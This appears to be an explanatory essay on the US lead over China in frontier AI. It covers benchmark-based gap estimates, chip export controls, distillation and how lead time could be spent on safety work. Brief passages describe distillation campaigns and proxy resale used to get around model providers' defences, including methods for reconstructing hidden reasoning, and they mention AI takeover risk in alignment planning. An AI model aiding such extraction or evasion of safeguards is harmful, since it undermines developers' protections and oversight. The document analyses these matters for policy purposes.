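# The United States' lead in frontier AI and developers' willingness to prioritise safety

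## What is a lead in frontier AI, and why might it affect safety?

A lead in frontier AI is how far one developer or country is ahead of another in AI capability, usually measured in months. The United States and China are the two countries with developers near the front, and the size of the American lead is disputed. A common claim in AI policy is that a country or company well ahead of its rivals can slow down and spend on making its systems safe without falling behind, while one in a close race cannot. People use this claim to support a good deal of policy, including limits on chip exports to China, and to argue both for and against regulating American developers.

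### The basic terms

"Frontier AI" has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several in use. Some governments set a threshold for training computation. The voluntary commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit define it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The useful meaning for thinking about a race is the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the frontier moves as models improve. "General-purpose" here means able to do a wide variety of tasks, as in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

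Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that these weights capture what the model has learned and determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Users of these "open-weight" models can also remove the safeguards.

Compute is the computing power available to train and run models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, ranks access to advanced chips as the most important ingredient in developing AI. A developer needs the same chips to train new models, run research experiments and serve paying customers, so it never has as much compute as it would like.

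A follower with less compute can still gain on a leader through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up part of the stronger model's ability. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this to American models on a large scale. (Anthropic sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in stopping the practice.)

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of this automation. If he is right, the weights of a strong model are worth more than the products built on them, because they can also be used to research the next model.

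### What safety costs a developer

Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against misuse, securing its weights, and alignment, which means getting the model to pursue the aims its developers intend. This work takes staff and compute that developers could otherwise use to improve and train the next model. The burden is often called the "alignment tax", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as extra computation and time that slow development.

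Delay is the most visible sacrifice a developer can make for safety. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Such a delay leaves the company with a weaker model than it could have had. A developer can also withhold a product, which loses revenue but still lets the company use the model internally. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, only to selected partners.

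Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is the company's own account. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

Some safety work pays for itself, though, because customers don't want products that cause accidents, such as a coding assistant that deletes their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. For many kinds of accident, fierce competition should make companies spend more on safety. The paper argues that the neglected work is forward-looking research on catastrophic but unlikely risks. The claim that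 a lead makes developers more willing to prioritise safety is therefore most plausible for this research, and companies in a close race may still spend heavily on safety that customers notice.

### The claim as a chain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the argument that a lead could help safety in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which rejects the argument, quotes him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra alignment work while AI systems were rapidly improving AI. Anthropic argues that in a neck-and-neck race with China, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

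According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), competitive pressure reduces safety through imitation. One company cuts its testing to release sooner, and the others cut theirs to keep up. They end in roughly the same order as before, with less safety than any of them wanted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits a 2016 model with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the claim that followers feel pressure to cut safety, but it is weaker support for the idea that a comfortable leader will be careful. It also raises the possibility that one side's large lead makes the other side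 more reckless.

Suppose Alder and Birch are two AI developers. Alder reaches a certain level of capability on 1 March 2030 and Birch reaches it on 1 September, so Alder has a six-month lead. The next level is a model that can do most AI research by itself. At full speed, Alder would reach it on 1 March 2031 and Birch, which has been catching up a little, on 1 July. Alder therefore has four months of slack, which is the time a rival needs to reach a given capability minus the time the leader needs at full speed. Alder can spend three months on testing and alignment, finish on 1 June, and still be first. If Birch were due to reach that level on 8 March instead, Alder would have only one week of slack, and a single worrying test result would force it to choose between continuing despite the result and coming second.

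For Alder's lead to make anyone safer, five things have to be true:

1. A lead exists.
2. The leader knows that it has one.
3. The lead leaves slack.
4. The leader chooses to spend the slack on safety.
5. The spending lowers the risk.

Each link in this chain can fail. For example, if Birch stole Alder's model weights, it could run the model on its own chips, and Alder's lead would largely disappear. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

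Alder may also be ahead without knowing it, because rivals don't show everything they have. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes Alex Stamos, who used to lead security at Facebook, warning that Chinese developers may well have very good models in private. A leader that cannot rule this out might keep racing against a rival who is far behind. A developer could also make the opposite mistake, slowing down because it wrongly thinks it has a four-month lead, and then lose.

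Even a real and known lead can leave little slack. The six-month lead in the example reflects past progress, but the slack depends on how quickly Birch moves next. If Birch distilled Alder's newest models, its date might move up from July to April, and most of the slack would be gone.

The effect of a lead on safety also depends on what the leader wants. Alder could use its four months to win customers or to get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States would treat safety as an important goal. They argue that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be aligned. Company leaders may be no different. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of plans for making advanced AI safe, assumes that a company with a short lead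 will be biased towards proceeding, even at a large risk of an AI takeover, to improve its odds of winning. This is a pessimistic assumption, though the document offers it only for planning purposes.

Finally, the extra time might not improve safety much. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. He compares studying them to doing human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks there is plenty to learn from current models and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. AI systems may do much of the safety research themselves, but the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that how much time they have still matters. A few months may be too short. The AI2040 summary says the resources in its short-lead plan are insufficient to ensure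 a high degree of safety.

Because all five links have to hold, someone can find each one likely and still doubt the claim. For illustration, if each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, a link can also hold partly, as when a leader uses only one month of a four-month lead for safety. A law or treaty could also make developers careful, even in a close race.

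### Company, national and internal leads

Arguments about "the lead" often confuse a country's lead with a company's. Suppose Alder, an American company, is four months ahead of Birch, a Chinese one, but only three weeks ahead of a second American company. The United States then has a four-month lead over China, but Alder could pause for only three weeks before its American competitor overtook it. Alder can use the country's four-month lead to slow down only if the other American company slows down too, which would probably take regulation or an agreement between them.

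Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, distinguishes a lead secured by the US government from a company's own lead. In his Plan B, the government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company can use only its own lead of two to nine months. These figures are assumptions that define the scenarios, but the difference between them shows how much the time available for safety work depends on who controls the lead. The AI2040 summary likewise notes that either an American or a foreign rival could overtake a company with a short lead.

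An internal lead is how far the models a company keeps to itself are ahead of the models on sale, which are the only ones outsiders can test. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary, which will make their position harder to judge. The internal models are the ones that matter for AI R&D automation, because they do the research. A company could therefore delay a release and look cautious to outsiders without slowing its research. *America First*, a post that calls its own argument speculation, treats this as an advantage, since American companies might slow progress in the capabilities they make public while preserving their lead in private. Whether that counts as slowing down depends on the risk, because holding back a release reduces misuse by customers but does nothing about a dangerous model that the company is already running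 internally.

### The main positions

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want the United States to build a larger lead and then use it to improve safety. Anthropic asks the US government to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

Others think the lead is already big enough to allow a slowdown now. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. Amodei partly agrees with both sides. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He also wants chip restrictions and better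 protection against theft and distillation so that China cannot overtake the United States.

Some critics distrust the whole idea of a US-China AI race. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology executives promoting the idea to politicians, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens Anthropic's beliefs on the subject to religious dogma. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the related claim that Chinese AI is unregulated, noting that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023.

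The remaining camp would seek an agreement, so that safety does not depend on anyone's lead. On a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a plan for the United States and China to remove the pressure to race by being highly transparent with each other about AI research. His organisation's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with regulation at home and expand from there. The think tank IFP wants the US government to use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a deal.

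## How far ahead is the United States, and what keeps the gap where it is?

The American lead is about six months by most measurements, as in the fictional example of Alder and Birch. The figure varies with the tests, the date and the method. American companies are ahead mainly because they have many more chips. Chinese companies stay close partly by learning from American models, and how much this helps them is the most disputed question on the subject.

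### Two kinds of gap

"Six months behind" can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. In the example, the backward-looking gap was six months and the forward-looking gap was four. Slack depends on the forward-looking gap, but people usually quote the backward-looking one because it can be calculated from past scores, while the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

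The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps differ whenever one side is improving faster. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on some scale and gains 16 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The leader had the follower's present score six months ago (8/16 of a year), which is the backward-looking gap. The follower will reach the leader's present score in eight months (8/12 of a year), which is the forward-looking gap. When the follower improves faster than the leader, as Birch does, the forward-looking gap is shorter than the backward-looking one.

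Real scores don't rise smoothly, though, because companies release models every few weeks or months. A new Chinese model also rarely scores exactly the same as an older American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) lists three ways to handle this. An analyst can count from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, count from the one that scores just below, or fit a trend line to each country's models and compare the lines. Trend lines are steadier, but they can hide a real break in the trend.

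Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, show how much this choice matters. The index puts many tests on one scale. For each test, Epoch estimates a difficulty D (the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent) and a slope s (how sharply scores rise with capability). In the usual form of this method, a model of capability C should score about 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). Epoch picks the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results at once.

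On this index, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 146.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released three months later, scores 145.3, and the models that two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, released in November and December score slightly lower still. The gap was three months if Qwen3 counts as a match for o3, but if a match requires an equal score, it was still open in December, more than seven months after o3's release. Neither reading is plainly wrong, because the error ranges of o3 and Qwen3 overlap almost entirely.

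Rankings are even more volatile. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index when it came out in July 2026. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

All of these measurements also miss models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, in June. Measurements based on public releases would therefore date that level of ability about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff first had it, though scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been the one that Anthropic later described. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds two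 months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, since there is some evidence that Chinese companies release theirs more quickly. This is one writer's personal estimate, and it would be too high if Chinese developers also have strong models in private, as Stamos suspects.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period was American. For 2026, Epoch compared the best open-weight models from any country with the best closed ones and found that the open-weight models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index. This is a fair proxy for the national gap because most leading Chinese models, including Kimi K3, are open-weight. The lower figure suggests that the gap has narrowed somewhat,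 though part of the difference may be because the two comparisons cover slightly different models.

Kimi K3 is a good case for seeing how the choice of tests changes the answer. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and its model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The list had no tests of cyber or biological capabilities and little serious mathematics. scaling01 then calculated the gap from two indexes within days of the launch:

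| Measure of Kimi K3's position | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking gap, from neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward-looking gap, from trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview | not calculated | about 8.6 to 11 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which developers can easily see and train for. scaling01 therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and trusts the Epoch index more. Kimi K3 scored below a then seven-month-old American model on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Kimi K3's Epoch-style score is scaling01's own preliminary calculation. The forward-looking figures are the least certain in the table because they also depend on an estimated score for Mythos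 Preview.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government agency, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. It placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to American models much newer than GPT-5. CAISI also thinks the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the agency probably has a political agenda and that the Artificial Analysis index showed the gap holding steady.

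The UK's AI Security Institute reached a different view of the trend in July 2026. It compared leading Chinese open-weight models, including the same DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed frontier models. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute found the Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The two agencies' estimates of the gap are close. They disagree mostly about the direction of the trend, which is harder to establish from a handful of releases.

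In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that an American and British assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The model led a table for building web pages, but its hacking ability matters more for safety.

Some well-known figures measure the gap in performance rather than time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. Converting that into months requires knowing how quickly scores on the same test rise, because a difference of a few points could be a week's progress on one test and a year's on another.

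### Why American companies have more chips

Estimates of the American lead in compute range from about fivefold to about fiftyfold, depending on what is counted. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. But China imports and rents many chips, so the gap in the compute each country can use is much smaller. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. For the two countries as a whole, the ratio is nearer five. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14 per cent, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also uses a fivefold advantage.

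China makes few advanced chips largely because it can't buy the equipment. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory. The United States banned sales of it to China in December 2024, and Chinese factories can't make enough. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

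The export controls have leaked badly. Lennart Heim's 2025 essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how errors in the 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China slightly modified versions of its restricted chips. In the largest failure he lists, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a front company. Those dies gave China roughly as much compute as a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas the smuggling cases known at the time typically involved tens of thousands of chips.

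Smuggling continues (one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips), but 80,000 Hours thinks Chinese companies get more access to chips by renting them. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from using the same chips in data centres abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Froman's interview includes a White House claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. In 2026 Chinese companies also legally bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards that fall just under the export limits.

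In the autumn of 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and data centres in the region then had spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has reportedly delayed its next models because it lacks chips. If those reports are right, rented compute had helped a good deal in keeping Chinese companies close to American ones.

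Chinese companies have less money than American ones, which helps explain the gap alongside export controls. Kyle Chan cited both constraints in testimony to the House select committee on China. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. On those figures, lower spending accounts for more of the difference in compute than higher prices do. The effects of limited capital and export controls are hard to separate, though, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them.

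A large advantage in compute also produces a surprisingly small lead in the quality of the best models. Heim compares chips to production lines in a factory. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product by concentrating on it, but it can't make many products or serve many customers. Controls therefore do more to limit how widely China can use AI than to stop it from building any single model. AI Futures Project adds that each country's chips are spread over many companies and uses, so no developer has close to the national total. Heim may have overestimated this effect in 2025, when he predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. In Epoch's scores for that December, the best American models were still well ahead.

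### From compute to months

IFP has tried to estimate how far behind the United States China should be, given its chips, and how much of that gap it closes through distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the sixteenfold US advantage in compute and uses the past relationship between compute and capability to convert this into a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 3.25 months to the lead, if every doubling adds the same amount.

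Using evidence such as experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half the lead. The remaining gap of about 6.5 months is close to what the indexes show. 80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which fits the same arithmetic because four times is two doublings, worth 6.5 months.

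The estimate is sound only if the compute ratio is about right for the companies that matter, the past relation between compute and capability still holds, Chinese and American developers use their chips about equally well, and experiments with R1 are a fair guide to copying a frontier model. ChinaTalk calls the evidence on the last point useful but scarce.

The match between the result and the observed gap is also weaker support than it looks, because other inputs could produce a match too. The table below keeps IFP's exchange rate of 3.25 months per doubling and changes the compute ratio and the size of the real gap. The nine-month gap is Epoch's average plus ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models.

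| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Left for distillation if the real gap is 6.5 months | Left for distillation if the real gap is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 1 month | nothing |

The top row is the most plausible because it uses the ratio between leading developers, which is a better input than the national ratio. Even in that row, unreleased models would cut the share left for distillation to four months. So 6.5 months is a reasonable estimate, but its margin of error is wide and probably extends further below it than people who quote it assume.

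The ChinaTalk article estimates that the total benefit of being behind is larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of it. It calls this benefit "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. Drafting in AI covers all the ways a follower gains from being behind a leader: distillation, published ideas, cheaper data, proven methods and theft, including theft of weights. In the article's illustration, a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for perhaps a tenth of the price. It also knows which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having limited public information.

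This is plausible, but hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's other adjustment. If the true gap is nine months and drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, China without drafting would be over 15 months behind, a larger gap than IFP estimates from compute. Better staff or methods at the American companies might explain the difference, but nobody has measured that.

### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

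Distillation has become more valuable as developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning. American developers now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that work, which takes a great deal of computation. A follower can avoid much of that computation by training on the finished solutions. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Catching up with a frontier model takes far more than 800,000 examples.

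Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In a February report, which AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, which concentrated on coding. In September Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

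These counts come from an interested party, but other sources offer some support. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and in September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. The practice is not illegal in itself, though Toner notes that these campaigns broke the American companies' terms of service.

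Evidence that the campaigns happened doesn't establish how much they helped. The number of messages indicates the effort involved, but the benefit depends on what the Chinese companies did with the answers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, by contrast, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's answer.

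Distillation may also limit those who rely on it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake Claude. According to a separate report, he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and he may well have had both reasons.

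American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, look for suspicious patterns of use and check reasoning that customers send back to them. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. It says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data, and that its measures might cost it about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent.

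These figures may overstate the long-term effect, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the new measures. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, where some sellers also offer their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning may not be enough, because researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding ability, because a customer can see the code and most of the steps the model took, and can run tests to find out which solutions work. The defences may therefore be weakest for coding, where a Chinese catch-up would matter most because it is the skill a developer most needs to automate AI research.

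### Could efficiency explain it instead?

An alternative explanation is that Chinese companies use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek claimed to have spent $6 million training a model that rivalled the best American ones, and it developed a widely admired method of reducing the memory a model needs. Scarce chips give Chinese engineers a strong reason to look for such savings. If they are better at finding them than American engineers, some of the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation is due to efficiency, and blocking distillation would widen the gap by less than IFP's estimate implies.

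ChinaTalk reports that Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect this. Finding better algorithms requires experiments that run on chips, so companies with more compute should find improvements faster. Chinese companies also publish many of their methods, which American companies can then use. In any case, ChinaTalk's author thinks Chinese innovations are far fewer than American ones.

Ho's argument is persuasive against the idea that China is ahead in efficiency overall, since an advantage that both sides soon share can't explain a lasting difference between them. The argument is weaker against the more modest claim that Chinese companies are very good at copying and refining, which would let them get more out of American ideas than an average follower could. That skill would count as drafting, and no published estimate separates its effect from that of distillation.

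If distillation was keeping Chinese developers six months closer to the United States, the gap should widen noticeably in 2027 as the new defences take effect. But the US government restricted rented chips in the same few months as those defences were introduced, so a wider gap would not show which measure had worked.

### The range of estimates

The better measurements support a US lead of four to eight months for released models. Estimates below four months mostly come from indexes that favour everyday coding and agent tasks, or from the weeks just after a strong Chinese release. The 14-month maximum in Epoch's data is real but comes from an earlier period. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could reach nine months, after Anthropic's newest model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed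 its methods, so part of that difference may come from the new tests.

Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models gives a lead of six to ten months, though the upper end depends on a guess about what companies have not released. The forward-looking gap, which is the time a cautious leader could use, is even less certain. scaling01's central estimates of 8.6 to 11 months assume that Chinese models keep improving at their recent pace, including any help they were getting from American models.

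## How does a lead turn into time for safety work?

The leader can spend time on safety work and stay in front, as long as the work delays it by less than its lead. This leaves little time, because the United States is probably less than a year ahead of China, and the leading American company is even closer to its domestic competitors. How much the safety work achieves depends a good deal on when the leader does it.

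### Slack and two ways to spend it

Choose a level of capability, such as a model that can do most AI research by itself. Let T_L be the date when the leader would reach it at full speed, and T_R the date when the nearest rival would reach it. Then:

slack = T_R − T_L

The leader can slow down for safety work and stay ahead as long as the delay is shorter than its lead over the nearest rival that won't slow down too. That rival may be in the same country or another.

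In the earlier example, Alder needed 12 months at full speed and Birch needed 16, so Alder had four months of slack. It planned to use three and keep one in reserve. It could pause for three months and put all its compute into safety work, or it could divert a fixed share of its compute to safety throughout. If research speed is proportional to compute, diverting 20 per cent would slow Alder to 80 per cent of full speed, so 12 months of research would take 15 (12/0.8). Under the same assumption, a developer that needs T months at full speed and accepts a delay of D months can divert D/(T + D) of its compute.

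Research probably slows by less than this, because a developer would cut its least useful experiments first. If speed is proportional to the square root of compute, Alder could give up 36 per cent of its compute and still work at 80 per cent of full speed (√0.64 = 0.8). The table assumes that Alder's supply of compute stays constant.

| Alder's policy | Finishing date | Compute spent on safety, in months of Alder's whole supply |
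|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 March 2031 | 0 |
| One three-month pause | 1 June 2031 | 3 |
| 20% diverted throughout, speed proportional to compute | 1 June 2031 | 3 |
| 36% diverted throughout, speed varying with the square root of compute | 1 June 2031 | 5.4 |

The fixed share looks at least as good as the pause on these figures, but much of the diverted compute goes to studying early, weak models. Real developers also keep adding chips, so a month at the end provides more compute than a month at the start.

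A late pause also leaves Alder more room to change its plans. Suppose that on 1 December 2030 Alder learns that Birch will finish on 1 April rather than 1 July. If Alder was saving its pause for the end, it can cancel the pause and still finish on 1 March. If it has diverted 20 per cent of its compute since the start, it has done only 7.2 months of research in nine months, and even at full speed from then on it would finish in late April, after Birch. But a late pause depends on managers agreeing to stop when their model is most valuable. If they refuse to stop, a company that has diverted a fixed share from the start will at least have done some safety work.

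A fixed share also needs a boundary between safety work and work that improves capabilities. The boundary is hard to draw because some work does both. For instance, a better method of getting a model to follow instructions makes it safer and more useful. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, want to limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities, and in November 2026 they wrote an article on how to define that work.

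### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument that a lead lets a developer be more cautious in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected the race to be closer if AI developers shared more of their code and ideas, because once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in compute and data, and more of them can work near the frontier.

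A close race makes it harder for the leader to pause. Bostrom imagined a case where controlling an advanced AI system takes six months of extra work that can't begin until the rest of the system is finished. A team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful team. With more teams near the frontier, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

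A close race also makes it harder to use safety measures that weaken the system. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, the developer that chooses the safe one could lose its lead while the handicap lasts. Bostrom thought that a developer with a large enough lead could accept a weaker system temporarily and use the time to find a safety method that weakens the system less, or to arrange enough international coordination to prevent anyone from building the unsafe version.

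Bostrom called his analysis preliminary and offered no data. Much of his argument about pausing depends on the premise that some safety work has to come late. If developers could do all of it in advance, a leader would need much less slack at the end. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much suggests that the premise is at least partly right. Bostrom also warned that a large lead makes one developer more likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He thought sharing code could make the race closer, while sharing safety techniques was plausibly good both for people alive today and for future generations.

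### Why later months may buy more

AI systems that can do research would get more work done in the same period. If they triple the speed of safety research, four months of slack yields as much work as a year at the old pace. At 20 times the speed, it yields as much as nearly seven years.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan in which a responsible leading company keeps improving its models until they can automate both AI research and safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy. The company then begins the "handoff", letting the AI systems take over designing their successors and managing the risks. It keeps some of its lead for after the handoff, because the AI systems will also need time to proceed safely.

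Slack is also worth most in the period after the leader has automated its research and before its rival has. Suppose Alder has just automated its research and Birch, four months behind, still relies mostly on people. Alder gets four months of fast safety research while Birch approaches at the old pace. Once Birch has automated its research too, it could close the remaining distance very quickly, because at 20 times the speed a company can do four months' worth of research in about six days. A rival that stole the leader's weights could end that period early.

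Greenblatt argues that a country with far more compute than its rival could match the compute its rival uses for capabilities and use the rest for safety. He thinks this would probably allow a moderate slowdown, but a shorter one if AI systems are already doing the research. For example, if a step in capability takes a year and progress is proportional to compute, cutting compute to a fifth adds four years. If AI systems have made research 20 times faster, the same step takes about 18 days, and the same cut adds only about ten weeks.

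### Work that extra labour can't hurry

Faster researchers don't speed up every part of the work. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher by September 2027. Each thinks about 50 times faster than a human, which multiplies out to the labour of 15 million people. Yet progress in algorithms is only about 50 times faster than before, because the copies have to wait for scarce compute to run their experiments. These numbers are guesses, but the reason for the bottleneck is sound.

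The parts of a safety project that AI can't speed up limit how much time faster AI systems save. Suppose a project would take people 23 months, of which AI systems can speed up 20. The other three months are spent on training runs and on people reading and checking results. If the AI systems work 20 times faster than people, the project takes four months (20/20 + 3). Making them ten times faster again shortens it by less than a month, to 3.1 months.

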